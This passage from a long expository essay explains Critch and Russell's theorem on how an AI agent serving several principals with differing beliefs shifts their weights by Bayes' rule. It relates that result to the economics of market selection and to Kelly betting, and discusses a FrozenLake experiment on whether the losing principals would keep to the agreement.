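These are Harsanyi's fixed weights, and Critch and Russell present his formula as a corollary of theirs. Harsanyi assumed that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility. Critch and Russell derive the weighted sum without that assumption, requiring only that the owners choose a Pareto-optimal policy from a set that includes randomised ones.

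The weights also stay fixed under the weaker condition that the owners give the same probabilities to everything the robot might observe. They could still disagree about, say, whether there is dry rot behind a wall that the robot cannot see through. The robot would use Alice's opinion about the rot when judging her interests and Bob's when judging his, but its observations would not shift influence from one to the other.

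With more than two principals, the formula has one term for each, and the hidden coin becomes a die with one face per principal. Suppose a third owner, Carol, thinks red and green equally likely, and all three start with equal weights. After a red cake, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 : 0.1 : 0.5, so Alice has 60%, Bob about 7% and Carol 33%. Alice still has nine times Bob's weight, as she would without Carol. A mixture is itself a POMDP, so one can also combine Alice and Bob first and add Carol afterwards, and Critch notes that the order makes no difference.

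### Two repairs

The theorem allows a principal to have a weight of zero, but a policy can then maximise the weighted sum without being Pareto-optimal as *Servant of Many Masters* defines it. Suppose Alice is certain that the cake will be red, Bob is still 90% sure that it will be green, and Alice has all the weight. Always giving her the cake maximises the weighted sum, at 30. Giving Bob the cake if it is green would raise his expected utility from 0 to 27 and leave Alice's at 30, because she is sure that the cake will not be green.

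Critch's first version and the paper by Desai et al. avoid the problem by using the weaker definition, which would count this change as an improvement only if Alice gained from it too. One can instead keep the stronger definition and require both weights to be positive. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that this requirement can exclude some Pareto-optimal policies when the frontier is curved. If a curve runs smoothly into a vertical edge, the point where they meet is Pareto-optimal, but it maximizes the weighted sum only if the second person's weight is zero. The paper also shows that the requirement excludes no Pareto-optimal policies when the attainable set has flat sides, as it does here, however many people there are. A policy here is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights.

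The other repair concerns situations that the robot avoids by its own choices. Suppose it first chooses between a large cake and a small one, and then divides the one it chose. A policy that takes the large cake and divides it well is Pareto-optimal even if the robot would have thrown the small one away. But the theorem, as stated, requires a good choice after every history, including those in which the robot took the small cake. Critch and Russell exempt histories whose observations have zero probability, but that does not help here, because only the robot's own choice rules out the small cake. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, likewise notes that optimal policies in general need not act well in states they never visit. He contrasts them with subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires players to choose well even in parts of the game they never reach.

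We cannot simply drop the unreached histories from the theorem. A robot that would throw away the large cake if it had it is right to take the small one, so every choice it actually makes is the best available given that plan. Yet both owners could expect more from a policy that took the large cake and shared it. An accurate version of the theorem has two parts. First, a policy that satisfies the formula after every history, for some pair of positive weights, is Pareto-optimal. Second, every Pareto-optimal policy satisfies the formula, for some pair of positive weights, after every history that it can reach. The owners can always rewrite such a policy's choices after the other histories so that it satisfies the formula everywhere, without making either of them worse off.

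### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes what follows if the owners insist on Pareto optimality. A reviewer of the paper by Desai et al., in a report published with it by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), doubted that people would insist on it, saying that they often prefer a fair arrangement to one that is Pareto-optimal but unfair to them. In the cake example, the bet is both Pareto-optimal and fair, at least in advance, since it gives both owners an expectation of 27. However, one of them will end up with no cake, and the example's utility functions leave out any objection to that in itself. The same reviewer thought that principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the robot to use them.

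Owners who insist on Pareto optimality still have to agree on the starting weights. Critch observes that a policy that serves one party and disregards the other can be Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Che and colleagues connect the weights to bargaining power. In one standard model of bargaining, the parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their utilities, each raised to a power that represents that party's strength. If both owners would get nothing without a deal, they settle on the bet on the colour whenever Alice has between 2/11 and 9/11 of the total strength (roughly 18% to 82%), so disagreements within this range don't affect what the robot does.

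The formula also leaves out what each owner could get without a deal. If their fallback is a cake cut in half, worth 20 to each, then starting weights of 0.1 and 0.9 produce a Pareto-optimal policy that Alice will reject, because she expects only 18 from it.

Finally, the weights may not determine a single policy. If Alice starts at exactly 2/11, where the corners (18, 29) and (27, 27) tie, a red cake raises her weight to 2/3, and halving the cake then scores the same as giving her all of it. Any way of breaking the tie is Pareto-optimal, but Alice will accept the deal only if the robot gives her all of a red cake with probability at least 2/9. If the owners want the point (22.5, 28), they must also instruct the robot to choose between the two options by tossing a fair coin whenever the cake is red. Critch suggested slightly changing the utility functions so that the frontier curves and each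 point on it has its own weights, but he left the details to later work.

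## How fast influence moves and who keeps it

Critch told Filan that the weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs "goes down and down and down", because the agent settles another small bet at every step. The likelihoods determine how fast it falls. Each observation multiplies the odds between Alice's weight and Bob's by a likelihood ratio, so after many observations the odds are a long product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

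log-odds after n observations = log(w₁ / w₂) + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

Here ℓᵢ = log(aᵢ / bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's models gave to observation i, given everything the robot had seen and done before it. Log-odds of zero mean equal weights. In the cake example, a red cake adds ln 9 (about 2.2) to the log-odds, and a green one subtracts the same amount.

### The average drift

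Suppose that the observations are independent of one another, and that outcome s has a true probability p(s), which Alice puts at a(s) and Bob at b(s). On average, each observation then changes the log-odds by the sum over all outcomes of p(s) × log(a(s) / b(s)). We can split this into one part for each owner by comparing each model with the truth. The relative entropy of the truth with respect to Alice's model, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

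D(p‖a) = the sum over all outcomes of p(s) × log(p(s) / a(s)).

It is zero if her probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Because log(a/b) equals log(p/b) − log(p/a),

average drift = D(p‖b) − D(p‖a).

Alice therefore tends to gain weight if her model has the lower relative entropy. By the law of large numbers, the average of the ℓs approaches this drift, so the log-odds grow roughly linearly and the odds grow exponentially.

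Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Alice says 60%, Bob says 50%, and they start with equal weights. Alice's relative entropy is zero, and Bob's is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.020.

After 100 tosses the log-odds are typically about 2, which means odds of about 7.5 to 1 in Alice's favour. After 500 tosses they are typically about 10, and the odds are over 20,000 to 1.

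Luck matters a good deal at first. Each head in place of a tail multiplies Alice's odds by 1.5, so 65 heads in 100 tosses would put her ahead by 57 to 1, while 55 would leave the owners almost exactly even. Bob has about an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and about a 1% chance after 500. When they sign the agreement, though, both owners expect to gain influence. Bob believes the coin is fair, and if it were, the log-odds would drift towards him by about 0.020 per toss.

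For small disagreements, the drift is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the predictions. If Alice predicts heads 51% of the time, Bob predicts 50%, and Alice is right, the drift is only 0.0002 per toss. But a robot may make observations far more often than people toss coins. At one independent observation per second, the same drift would typically bring the odds to about 30 million to 1 within a day. Real sensor readings are seldom independent, and if both owners' models predict that the next second will look much like the last, most readings will barely change the weights.

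The effect of the odds on the robot's behaviour depends on the owners' utilities. Suppose the robot divided a cake after every toss, with the same three options and utilities as before, and each owner's utilities added up from cake to cake. Bob would get no cake while the odds were above 2 to 1, which they reach after about 35 tosses at the average rate. The decline is smoother in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a QuantEcon lecture in which a planner can divide a good in any proportion between two people. Each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume, and their share equals their current weight. Under these assumptions, Bob would typically get about 12% after 100 tosses and less than 0.005% after 500. However, a low weight doesn't hurt Bob when Alice has no stake in the decision. If she doesn't care whether the robot vacuums, it will vacuum for Bob even at odds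 of 20,000 to 1.

Alice can also gain influence when both owners are wrong. Suppose it really rains on 39% of days. Bob's forecast of 20% is 19 points too low and Alice's forecast of 60% is 21 points too high, but the odds still drift slowly towards Alice because each rainy day triples her odds and each dry day only halves them. She gains in the long run if it rains on more than about 38.7% of days. The "less wrong" forecast is the one with the lower relative entropy, which depends on the ratios between probabilities, not their differences.

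In a similar case from the QuantEcon simulations, one person believed that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and the other expected mostly high values. In each period, a fair coin flip determined which of these two distributions the observation came from, so neither person was right. The relative entropies were 0.07 for the first person and 0.28 for the second. After 100 periods, the first person's share averaged 93% over 10,000 runs.

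A principal who gave zero probability to something that happens loses all influence at once. If Bob is certain that it never rains in August, the first August shower multiplies his weight by zero, and no later correct predictions can restore it. If he had instead put the chance of rain at 0.1% each day and Alice had put it at 60%, a shower would have multiplied the odds against him by 600, and seven dry days would have reversed that.

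### What stops the drift

So far, each owner has kept to one fixed forecast. Suppose instead that they both consider two possibilities, a wet summer with rain on 60% of days and a dry one with rain on 20%. Alice gives the wet summer a probability of 75% and Bob gives it 25%. If the summer is wet, they both eventually become convinced that it is, and from then on they make nearly the same forecast each day. The likelihood ratio therefore approaches 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If they started with equal weights, Alice ends up with 75% of the weight and Bob keeps 25%. No weather could take the ratio above 3 or below ⅓, because neither owner ruled out the possibility that the other favoured.

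If the owners are equally wrong, their weights don't drift on average, but they don't settle down either. Suppose the coin is fair, Alice says 60% heads and Bob says 40%. Each head multiplies Alice's odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of ten heads after 100 tosses, which is ordinary, puts her ahead by 58 to 1, and a surplus of ten tails puts Bob ahead by as much. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, describe this case for investors who never revise their forecasts. If the investors' relative entropies are equal, the likelihood ratio swings forever between values near zero and arbitrarily large ones.

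Disagreements about the distant future leave the weights unchanged because, as with the dry rot behind the wall, the robot never observes anything that bears on them. Alice and Bob might disagree about whether a weedkiller will ruin the soil in twenty years. If their models make the same predictions about everything the robot will see before it wears out, neither owner gains influence from being right about the soil.

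The robot's own choices can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the example of the single cake in a dark room, turning on the light slightly lowers both owners' utility. If Alice starts with 2% of the weight, the robot will give Bob the cake whatever its colour, so it leaves the light off and the weights stay at 2% and 98%.

### The market selection hypothesis

Economists had studied the same dynamics in markets. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition favours firms that act as if they maximised profits, whether or not their managers calculate anything. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied a similar idea to shares, arguing that traders who forecast better would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more influence on prices. Blume and Easley (2008) trace this history in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* and call the idea the market selection hypothesis.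 They report that nobody had formally investigated it until recently.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied the hypothesis by way of Pareto-optimal allocations. Imagine a planner who divides a limited supply of one good between two people in every period. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the planner's starting weights, and let β₁ and β₂ be the people's discount factors, meaning how much each values utility in the next period relative to utility now. P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities they gave to the history h of the first t periods. Each person's marginal utility, u′(c), is the value of a little more of the good to someone who already consumes c. If the allocation is Pareto-optimal, then after every history

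λ₁ × β₁ᵗ × P₁(h) × u₁′(c₁) = λ₂ × β₂ᵗ × P₂(h) × u₂′(c₂).

If the left side were larger, the planner could raise the weighted sum of expected utilities by moving a crumb from the second person to the first after that history. Rearranging gives

u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = (λ₁ / λ₂) × (β₁ / β₂)ᵗ × P₁(h) / P₂(h).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio from Critch's theorem, and the λs correspond to his starting weights. Suppose the discount factors are equal and the likelihood ratio grows without limit in Alice's favour. Alice can never consume more than the whole supply, so her marginal utility cannot approach zero, and Bob's must grow without limit. Blume and Easley assume this happens only as consumption approaches zero, so Bob's consumption must approach zero.

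In their terms, a trader vanishes if consumption tends to zero and survives otherwise. This is a weak sense of survival, since a survivor may have almost nothing most of the time. For independent observations, each trader has a survival index,

log(discount factor) − relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's model,

and any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, as long as the total supply of the good stays within fixed bounds. In an economy that grows or shrinks fast enough, they can matter.

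Patience can therefore make up for bad forecasts. In the coin example, suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.95 per toss and Bob's is 0.97. Bob's advantage in patience is ln(0.97 / 0.95) ≈ 0.0208 per toss, which slightly exceeds the 0.0201 he loses by being wrong about the coin. He therefore survives and Alice vanishes, even though she is right. Critch's formula gives the same result because it counts discounting as part of each owner's utility. The robot's weights still drift towards Alice, but Bob cares so much more than she does about the later periods that he gets most of the good in them despite his low weight.

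Blume and Easley also compare traders who learn by Bayes' rule. If the traders are equally patient and all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate still vanish. Suppose each day is rainy, cloudy or sunny. Alice assumes, correctly, that cloudy and sunny days are equally common, so she has only the chance of rain to estimate. Bob makes no such assumption, so he has two quantities to estimate and learns more slowly. The odds in Alice's favour grow without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of days, so they need a hundred times as many days to grow tenfold. This is far slower than the exponential growth between fixed forecasts.

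Beker and Espino show that if both parties have the same number of quantities to estimate, and neither has ruled out the truth, the likelihood ratio converges to a limit that depends on how much prior probability each gave to values near the truth. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown chance x of heads. Alice thinks every value of x is equally likely, while Bob favours values near one half, with a prior density of 6x(1 − x). If the true value is 0.6, Bob's density there is 1.44 and Alice's is 1. If they start with equal weights, Bob ends up with about 59% of the total weight and Alice with about 41%, even though both eventually forecast the coin correctly.

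Beker and Espino also show that a planner need not remember every past event. An allocation that is Pareto-optimal for people with different priors depends on history, but the planner can continue the plan from the current state, the likelihood ratio and each person's current beliefs about the unknown probabilities. A household robot could do the same if each owner's utility were a sum of daily utilities. Critch's theorem also allows utilities that depend on the whole course of the summer, in which case the robot may need to remember more.

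All these results also apply to complete markets, where people can trade in advance on every event that might occur, because trade in such markets leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, traders have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors. Their shares of total wealth change exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of their models, without anyone planning this or keeping track of the weights.

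In incomplete markets the better forecaster may have no way to profit. Coury and Sciubba (2009) explain in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that accurate traders gain at others' expense only if they can bet on the events they disagree about. They prove that traders with false beliefs can survive when such bets are unavailable, even if they are also less patient. Blume and Easley give an example in which the accurate trader vanishes. Two people can save only by buying a single asset, and one of them overestimates its return. The optimist therefore saves more and grows richer. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5% in nine periods. If the accurate trader could have bet directly on the return, the optimist would have lost.

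Restricting the robot would have a similar effect. If the owners forbade it to consider the cake's colour when choosing, neither could win the other's share by predicting the colour. They would give up a bet they both want, though some economists see a case for such limits. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to rank market structures when people's beliefs differ.

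Even in complete markets, several traders can survive if they defer to one another a little. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, study traders who average their own fixed forecast with the market's. Suppose heads comes up 60% of the time, Alice's own forecast is 70% and Bob's is 40%. If they ignored the market, Bob's share of the wealth would shrink toward zero. Suppose instead that each weights their own forecast and the market's equally. When Alice has nearly all the wealth, the market's forecast is close to 70%, so Bob moves to about 55%, which is nearer the truth than her 70%, and he gains on her. When Bob has nearly all of it, the market's forecast is close to 40%, so Alice moves to about 55% and gains on him, which means neither can drive the other out. Dindo and Massari prove that if at least two traders err in opposite directions and defer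 enough to the market, the market's forecast becomes more accurate than any trader's own.

### What Critch's theorem added

Critch's 2017 papers do not discuss the literature on market selection. Critch and Russell review work on agents with several objectives and say that none of it covers principals with differing beliefs, but they cite nothing on market selection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, announced the theorem in *New paper* (2017) as a new result in the theory of conflict resolution. Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues also thought the work was new. One of them criticised it for overlooking research on fair outcomes in repeated games, but did not mention market selection.

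Economists knew the central rule before 2017: a Pareto-optimal planner multiplies each person's fixed weight by that person's likelihood. When Filan asked Critch why nobody had proved the theorem earlier, Critch guessed that some researchers studied sequential decisions, others studied disagreement, and nobody had combined the two. But economists had combined them by 2000, when Alvaro Sandroni published a proof that, among equally patient traders in complete markets, those with less accurate beliefs vanish. Blume and Easley's paper extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy with a bounded supply. In the 2008 survey, the central rule follows in a few lines from what Blume and Easley call standard arguments.

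Critch extended the rule to agents that do more than divide goods. In the economists' models, the planner's choices do not affect later events, such as harvests and dividends, or what the planner learns. Critch's agent acts on a world that it only partly sees, and its actions affect what it observes later, so his formula uses Pearl's "do" and his agent may give something up to turn on a light. Critch also does not need the economists' assumptions that each person consumes a private share of a single good, that each extra unit is worth less than the last, and that utility adds up over time. Alice and Bob can have conflicting wishes about the same room, and the attainable set is convex because the robot can randomise, whereas the economists' models rely on diminishing marginal utility to make it convex.

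The economists had studied the long run in much more depth than Critch. His theorem covers a fixed number of steps and does not show how fast weights move or under what conditions a principal keeps some influence. The relative entropy calculations also apply to his robot if its observations are independent and its actions do not affect them. But the survival results assume that the planner can divide the good as finely as it likes, and they do not cover an agent whose choices determine which disagreements it gets evidence about.

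## In what sense the reweighting is a bet

Critch describes a machine that follows a Pareto-optimal policy as a device for settling bets. In his example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. During negotiations, Alice can ask for more influence if the Horsemen appear and offer Bob more if they don't, and both will expect to gain. A policy is not Pareto-optimal if they could still add a bet that both want.

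The theorem also fixes the size of the bet. The Horsemen's arrival multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a day without them divides it by 8. Gamblers normally choose their stakes, but Alice and Bob have no say in these factors once they have agreed on the starting weights. The factors would be the same if both treated their weight as money and bet it according to the Kelly criterion.

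### Kelly betting

A Kelly bettor stakes whatever amount maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the idea in 1956. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor never risks everything on an uncertain event. Suppose a ticket costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, and the bettor thinks the event has probability p. If p is above m, they spend a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of their wealth on tickets. If p is below m, they stake a fraction (m − p) / m of their wealth on the event not happening.

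Suppose Alice and Bob have $120 each and trade tickets that pay $1 if it rains. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 60%, and Bob thinks it is 20%. At a price of 40 cents, Alice spends a third of her money, $40, on 100 tickets. Bob stakes half of his, $60, which is exactly what he needs to sell her those tickets, since he receives $40 for them and owes $100 if it rains. The market price is 40 cents because at any other price, one of them would want to trade more tickets than the other.

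If it rains, Alice ends up with $180 and Bob with $60. If it stays dry, she has $80 and he has $160. So the ratio of her wealth to his triples after rain and halves after a dry day, just as the ratio of their weights does.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that this holds for any number of Kelly bettors. The market price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by p / m, which is 1.5 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis in the same way, multiplying it by the hypothesis's likelihood and dividing by the average likelihood. They assume that bettors do not treat the price as evidence of what others know, much as Critch assumes that the owners have finished learning from each other.

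The match is easier to see if Alice and Bob place the same bets differently. Each bets all their money, dividing it between the outcomes according to their probabilities. Alice puts $72 on rain and $48 on dry weather, and Bob puts $24 on rain and $96 on dry weather. They then split the whole $240 in proportion to what each bet on the outcome that occurred. If it rains, Alice provided $72 of the winning $96, so she takes three quarters of the pool, or $180. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives betting in proportion to one's probabilities as the investment rule of a Bayesian who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible on average. Each person's bet on rain is their wealth times their probability of rain, and splitting the pool in proportion to these bets normalizes them, as the denominator does in Bayes' rule.

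We can also picture a single Bayesian as a group of bettors, with hypotheses in place of people and probabilities in place of money. Suppose a neighbour has $240 and thinks Alice's and Bob's forecasts equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance of rain at 40%. A bookmaker offers everyone even odds. By the Kelly formula, Alice stakes $24 on rain and Bob stakes $72 on dry weather, a net $48 on dry weather. The neighbour makes the same $48 bet. If it rains, she has $192 left, and so do Alice and Bob between them. Alice now has three times as much as Bob, and the neighbour now thinks Alice's forecast three times as likely to be right, so her next bet will match theirs too. Critch's robot resembles this neighbour, except that each of its hypotheses comes with a utility function.

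### Why stake weight by this formula?

The Kelly formula suits people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that most attempts to justify it on other grounds fail. For example, someone who cares only about their expected wealth shouldn't follow Kelly even if they bet repeatedly, though repeated betting is a common justification for it. If they can bet at even odds on an event they think is 51% likely, they should stake everything each time, while a Kelly bettor would stake only 2%. After ten rounds they have about a 0.1% chance of having any money left, but their expected wealth has grown by 22%. The post concludes that Kelly betting is still a decent rule of thumb for money, because people's utility seems roughly logarithmic in money.

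There is no similar reason to think that Alice's utility is logarithmic in her weight. In the cake example, what she receives changes only when her weight passes 1/3 or 2/3. If she were betting weight for her own benefit, she would care only about crossing those thresholds. Starting from equal weights, she stakes 40 of her 50 percentage points on red under the Kelly formula. Any stake above about 17 points would serve her just as well, because she would still get all of a red cake and none of a green one.

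With other starting weights, she would do better by departing from the Kelly formula. Suppose she starts with 60% of the weight and Bob with 40%. The market price of a bet on red is then 58 cents per dollar. Under the formula, she stakes about 46 points, which leaves her with 93% of the weight if the cake is red and 14% if it is green, and she expects 27. If she staked only 20 points, she would have 74% after red and 40% after green. The robot would give her all of a red cake and half of a green one, so she would expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29.

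Bob would object to the smaller bet because it would cut his expectation from 27 to 18. The result, (29, 18), is also Pareto-optimal, but by the theorem it maximizes the weighted sum only if Alice's starting weight is at least 9/11 (about 82%), so she would be getting the deal of a much stronger negotiator. With the weights they agreed on, the larger bet has a weighted sum of 27, and the smaller one has 0.6 × 29 + 0.4 × 18 = 24.6.

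The Kelly stakes are therefore justified collectively, because they make the policy maximise the sum that the owners agreed on, even if an owner seeking to gain from holding weight would choose different stakes. Someone who cared about Alice and Bob in the ratio 60 to 40, and judged each one's prospects by that person's own beliefs, would have them bet this way.

Self-interest still explains why both owners accept the bet in place of an even split. Suppose they start with equal weights, and the value of half a cake rises from 20 towards 30. Each owner prefers the bet on the colour until half a cake is worth 27. The robot starts halving the cake at the same point, because after a red cake, giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it scores whatever half a cake is worth. Bob keeps 10% of the weight after a red cake, but this gets him no cake. On this view, the 10% reflects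 how little he cared, in advance, about being treated badly in a case he thought unlikely.

The match with Bayes' rule holds only if everyone bets the full Kelly amount. Many gamblers bet a fixed fraction of it, to reduce their risk or because they don't fully trust their own probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount with a belief between one's own and the market's, as Dindo and Massari's deferential traders do. If Alice and Bob both bet half the Kelly amount, the first market price is still 40 cents, but after a rainy day she has $150 and he has $90. The ratio of their wealth is then 5 to 3 instead of the 3 to 1 it would be under Bayes' rule, and the next price is 45 cents instead of 50.

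A robot whose weights moved too little in this way could miss improvements that both owners want. Suppose it used a quarter of the Kelly stakes in the cake example, starting from equal weights. A red cake would raise Alice's weight to only 60%, and a green cake would raise Bob's to the same level. The robot would therefore halve every cake, giving each owner 20 when both could have expected 27.

### Weight is not cake

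Weights are more like an exchange rate between Alice's utility and Bob's than like money. Nobody spends them, so Alice's weight does not fall when the robot works in the garden for a day.

Alice and Bob also have to settle their starting weights by bargaining, whereas in a market those weights depend on what people own and what others will pay for it. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* has an example in which the first person expects to receive half of all future goods, and the second expects the first to receive 71% of them. The second person's optimism raises the market value of what the first person owns, giving the first a starting weight of about 59%.

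How much an owner receives for a given weight depends on the utility functions. Suppose the robot can divide a cake in any proportion, Alice's weight is w, and her share is x. If each owner's utility is the logarithm of their share, the robot keeps moving cake towards Alice until a further crumb would add as much to the weighted sum through her as it would take away through Bob. This happens when

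w / x = (1 − w) / (1 − x),

so x = w, and her share equals her weight. If utility is simply proportional to the amount of cake, every crumb is worth the same to both, and the owner with more weight gets the whole cake. A third possibility extends the original payoffs to a divisible cake, with utility rising steadily from 0 to 20 over the first half and from 20 to 30 over the second. The split then still changes only at weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

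| Alice's weight | Her share, logarithmic utility | Her share, proportional utility | Her share, 0/20/30 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | none | none |
| 40% | 40% | none | half |
| 60% | 60% | all | half |
| 90% | 90% | all | all |

If the owners start with equal weights and disagree about the colour as before, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 50% to 90% in every column, but how much cake she gains depends on the owners' utility functions. With logarithmic utility, her share also rises from 50% to 90%, so the owners have in effect made a Kelly bet with the cake. More cautious owners would bet less of it. If each owner's utility were −1/x, where x is that owner's share, weights of 9 to 1 would divide the cake 3 to 1, and Alice's share would rise to only 75%.

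*Diverse Beliefs* (Brown and Rogers, 2010) gives a condition like Blume and Easley's that covers these smooth cases and does not restrict how people form their beliefs. When the weights change, attitudes to risk determine how much consumption shifts between people.

### The literal bet

The bet is literal in terms of what the owners receive, since the colour decides who gets the cake. Each owner also prefers their own side of the deal. Alice expects 27 from hers and would expect only 3 from Bob's. Brown and Rogers derive a similar result for markets and call it rational overconfidence. Everyone thinks their chosen plan is at least as good as any other they could have afforded, so people with equal wealth and the same tastes but different beliefs can all expect to do better than the others.

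The owners bet their weight by the Kelly formula only by analogy. The analogy gives the right weights after every observation, but neither owner has to value weight or choose a stake. Some changes in weight do not correspond to any bet. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and give red probabilities of 60% and 40%, seeing the colour shifts the weights to 60:40 in favour of whoever thought that colour more likely. The robot halves the original cake in both cases. The theorem requires only that the robot act as if it used these weights, and here a robot with fixed equal weights would act the same way.

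Not every response to an observation settles a bet. Critch and Russell expect only some "degree" of bet-settling when the owners disagree about something that would have affected their decisions anyway. In the earlier example, a rainy day raised Alice's weight from a third to 60% and sent the robot out to garden. The value of gardening had not changed, so the robot switched only because Alice's better forecast had increased her weight. But if the rain had also watered the garden, cutting her gain from a day's gardening from 0.3 to 0.1, her weighted gain would have been 0.06 and Bob's weighted loss 0.08. The robot would then have stayed indoors even though she had won the bet.

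Alice and Bob accept all the robot's future bets at once, when they choose its policy. The theorem assumes that neither can withdraw later, whereas a gambler who loses a round can refuse the next one.

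## Whether the losers keep to the agreement and report their beliefs truthfully

Critch and Russell suggest that parties might reach agreement more often if they made the bets in their contract explicit, provided they were still willing to honour it once they knew who had won. The theorem assumes that they are willing and that everyone's beliefs are openly known. Desai and colleagues worried that a party who expects little more from the agent "may be tempted to end cooperation", so they ran an experiment to see how the losing party's prospects change over time.

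### The frozen lake experiment

The experiment used a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west to reach a goal. The modified version has two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for. The agent can always observe which square it is on. The only thing hidden from it is the coin in the mixture, which here determines both whether the ice is slippery and which goal counts.

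The policy needs an action for every square and every pair of weights, and the weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Desai and colleagues therefore used point-based value iteration, which computes plans for a finite sample of beliefs (331 here). At any other belief, the agent follows whichever of those plans scores best.

In the first run, moves could not fail, and the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under principal 1's model and 0.8 under principal 2's, so it multiplied the odds in principal 1's favour by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes the odds had grown by a factor of 1.25⁸, or about 6, and in the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. If the weights had started equal, principal 1 would by then have had about 86% of the total weight. In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. Principal 1's model gave this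 a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing principal expected at each step by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times from each position and pair of weights that occurred in the two runs. The simulations used the losing principal's own model of the ice. In the first run, principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, principal 1 could expect no reward after the first slip.

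Principal 2's confidence was reasonable. Under principal 2's model, eight successes in a row have a probability of about 17%, which is unlucky but unremarkable, and a single later slip would take all the weight away from principal 1. If goal 1 was still six moves away when the agent turned, principal 2 would have thought a slip on the way 74% likely, and with two moves left, 36% likely. A loser like this has some reason to keep to the agreement almost until the end. Principal 1's estimate is harder to interpret, because in the simulation principal 1 still believes that moves never fail even after seeing one fail. A real person would probably abandon that belief, but would not regain any weight by doing so.

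Neither principal could leave, so the experiment shows when a loser no longer has reason to stay, but not what the loser would then do. Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues also found the experiment too limited. One wanted more experiments, including one in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, as the theory allows. The other pointed out that the grid has very few states, and objected to the term "reinforcement learning", which means learning from rewards by trial and error, whereas this agent computes its actions from models it has from the start. These criticisms matter little if the experiment is only an illustration, since the agent's shift toward the better predictor follows from Bayes' rule. They matter more for anyone who wants to build such a robot, because a household has far more states than a grid and both owners' models of it will be wrong,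 while in each run of the experiment one principal was exactly right.

### Why the loser would want to leave

Suppose the robot has seen a red cake and is about to give all of it to Alice. Bob would like to renegotiate, but Alice refuses because she would lose any slice he gained. More generally, after any history, the rest of the policy maximises the weighted sum with the current weights, so it is still Pareto-optimal by the owners' updated beliefs as long as both weights are positive. The agreement is therefore stable if changing it requires both owners' consent.

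The agreement is not stable if one owner can end it alone. Suppose either owner can unplug the robot after seeing the colour of the cake, and that they would then cut the cake in half themselves. Bob would unplug the robot if the cake was red, and Alice would if it was green. Each would end up with half a cake, worth 20, whereas a binding agreement would have let each expect 27, so when buying the robot both would have preferred one that neither could unplug.

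A penalty for quitting would also work if it cost the loser at least 20, the value of the half cake that quitting would secure. With a smaller penalty, the owners can still make a smaller bet. Suppose that quitting costs 5, which leaves the loser with 15, and that the robot can cut the cake in any proportion, with utility again rising steadily between the original values. The loser will stay if the robot gives them three eighths of the cake, which is worth 15. The winner gets five eighths, worth 22.5, so in advance each owner expects

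0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.75.

They keep a quarter of the 7 units that the full bet would have added.

In a long agreement, a loser who still holds his original beliefs can have less reason to leave than one who has seen his mistake, because he expects to regain his weight. In the earlier example, Alice predicts the coin correctly, Bob believes it is fair, and after 500 tosses he has almost no weight left. If he still believes the coin is fair, he expects the odds to recover slightly faster than they fell, which would bring him level with Alice again after nearly 500 more tosses. He may well stay if the agreement has thousands of tosses to run, and leave if it has only a hundred. But if the first 500 tosses convince him that Alice was right, he expects no recovery.

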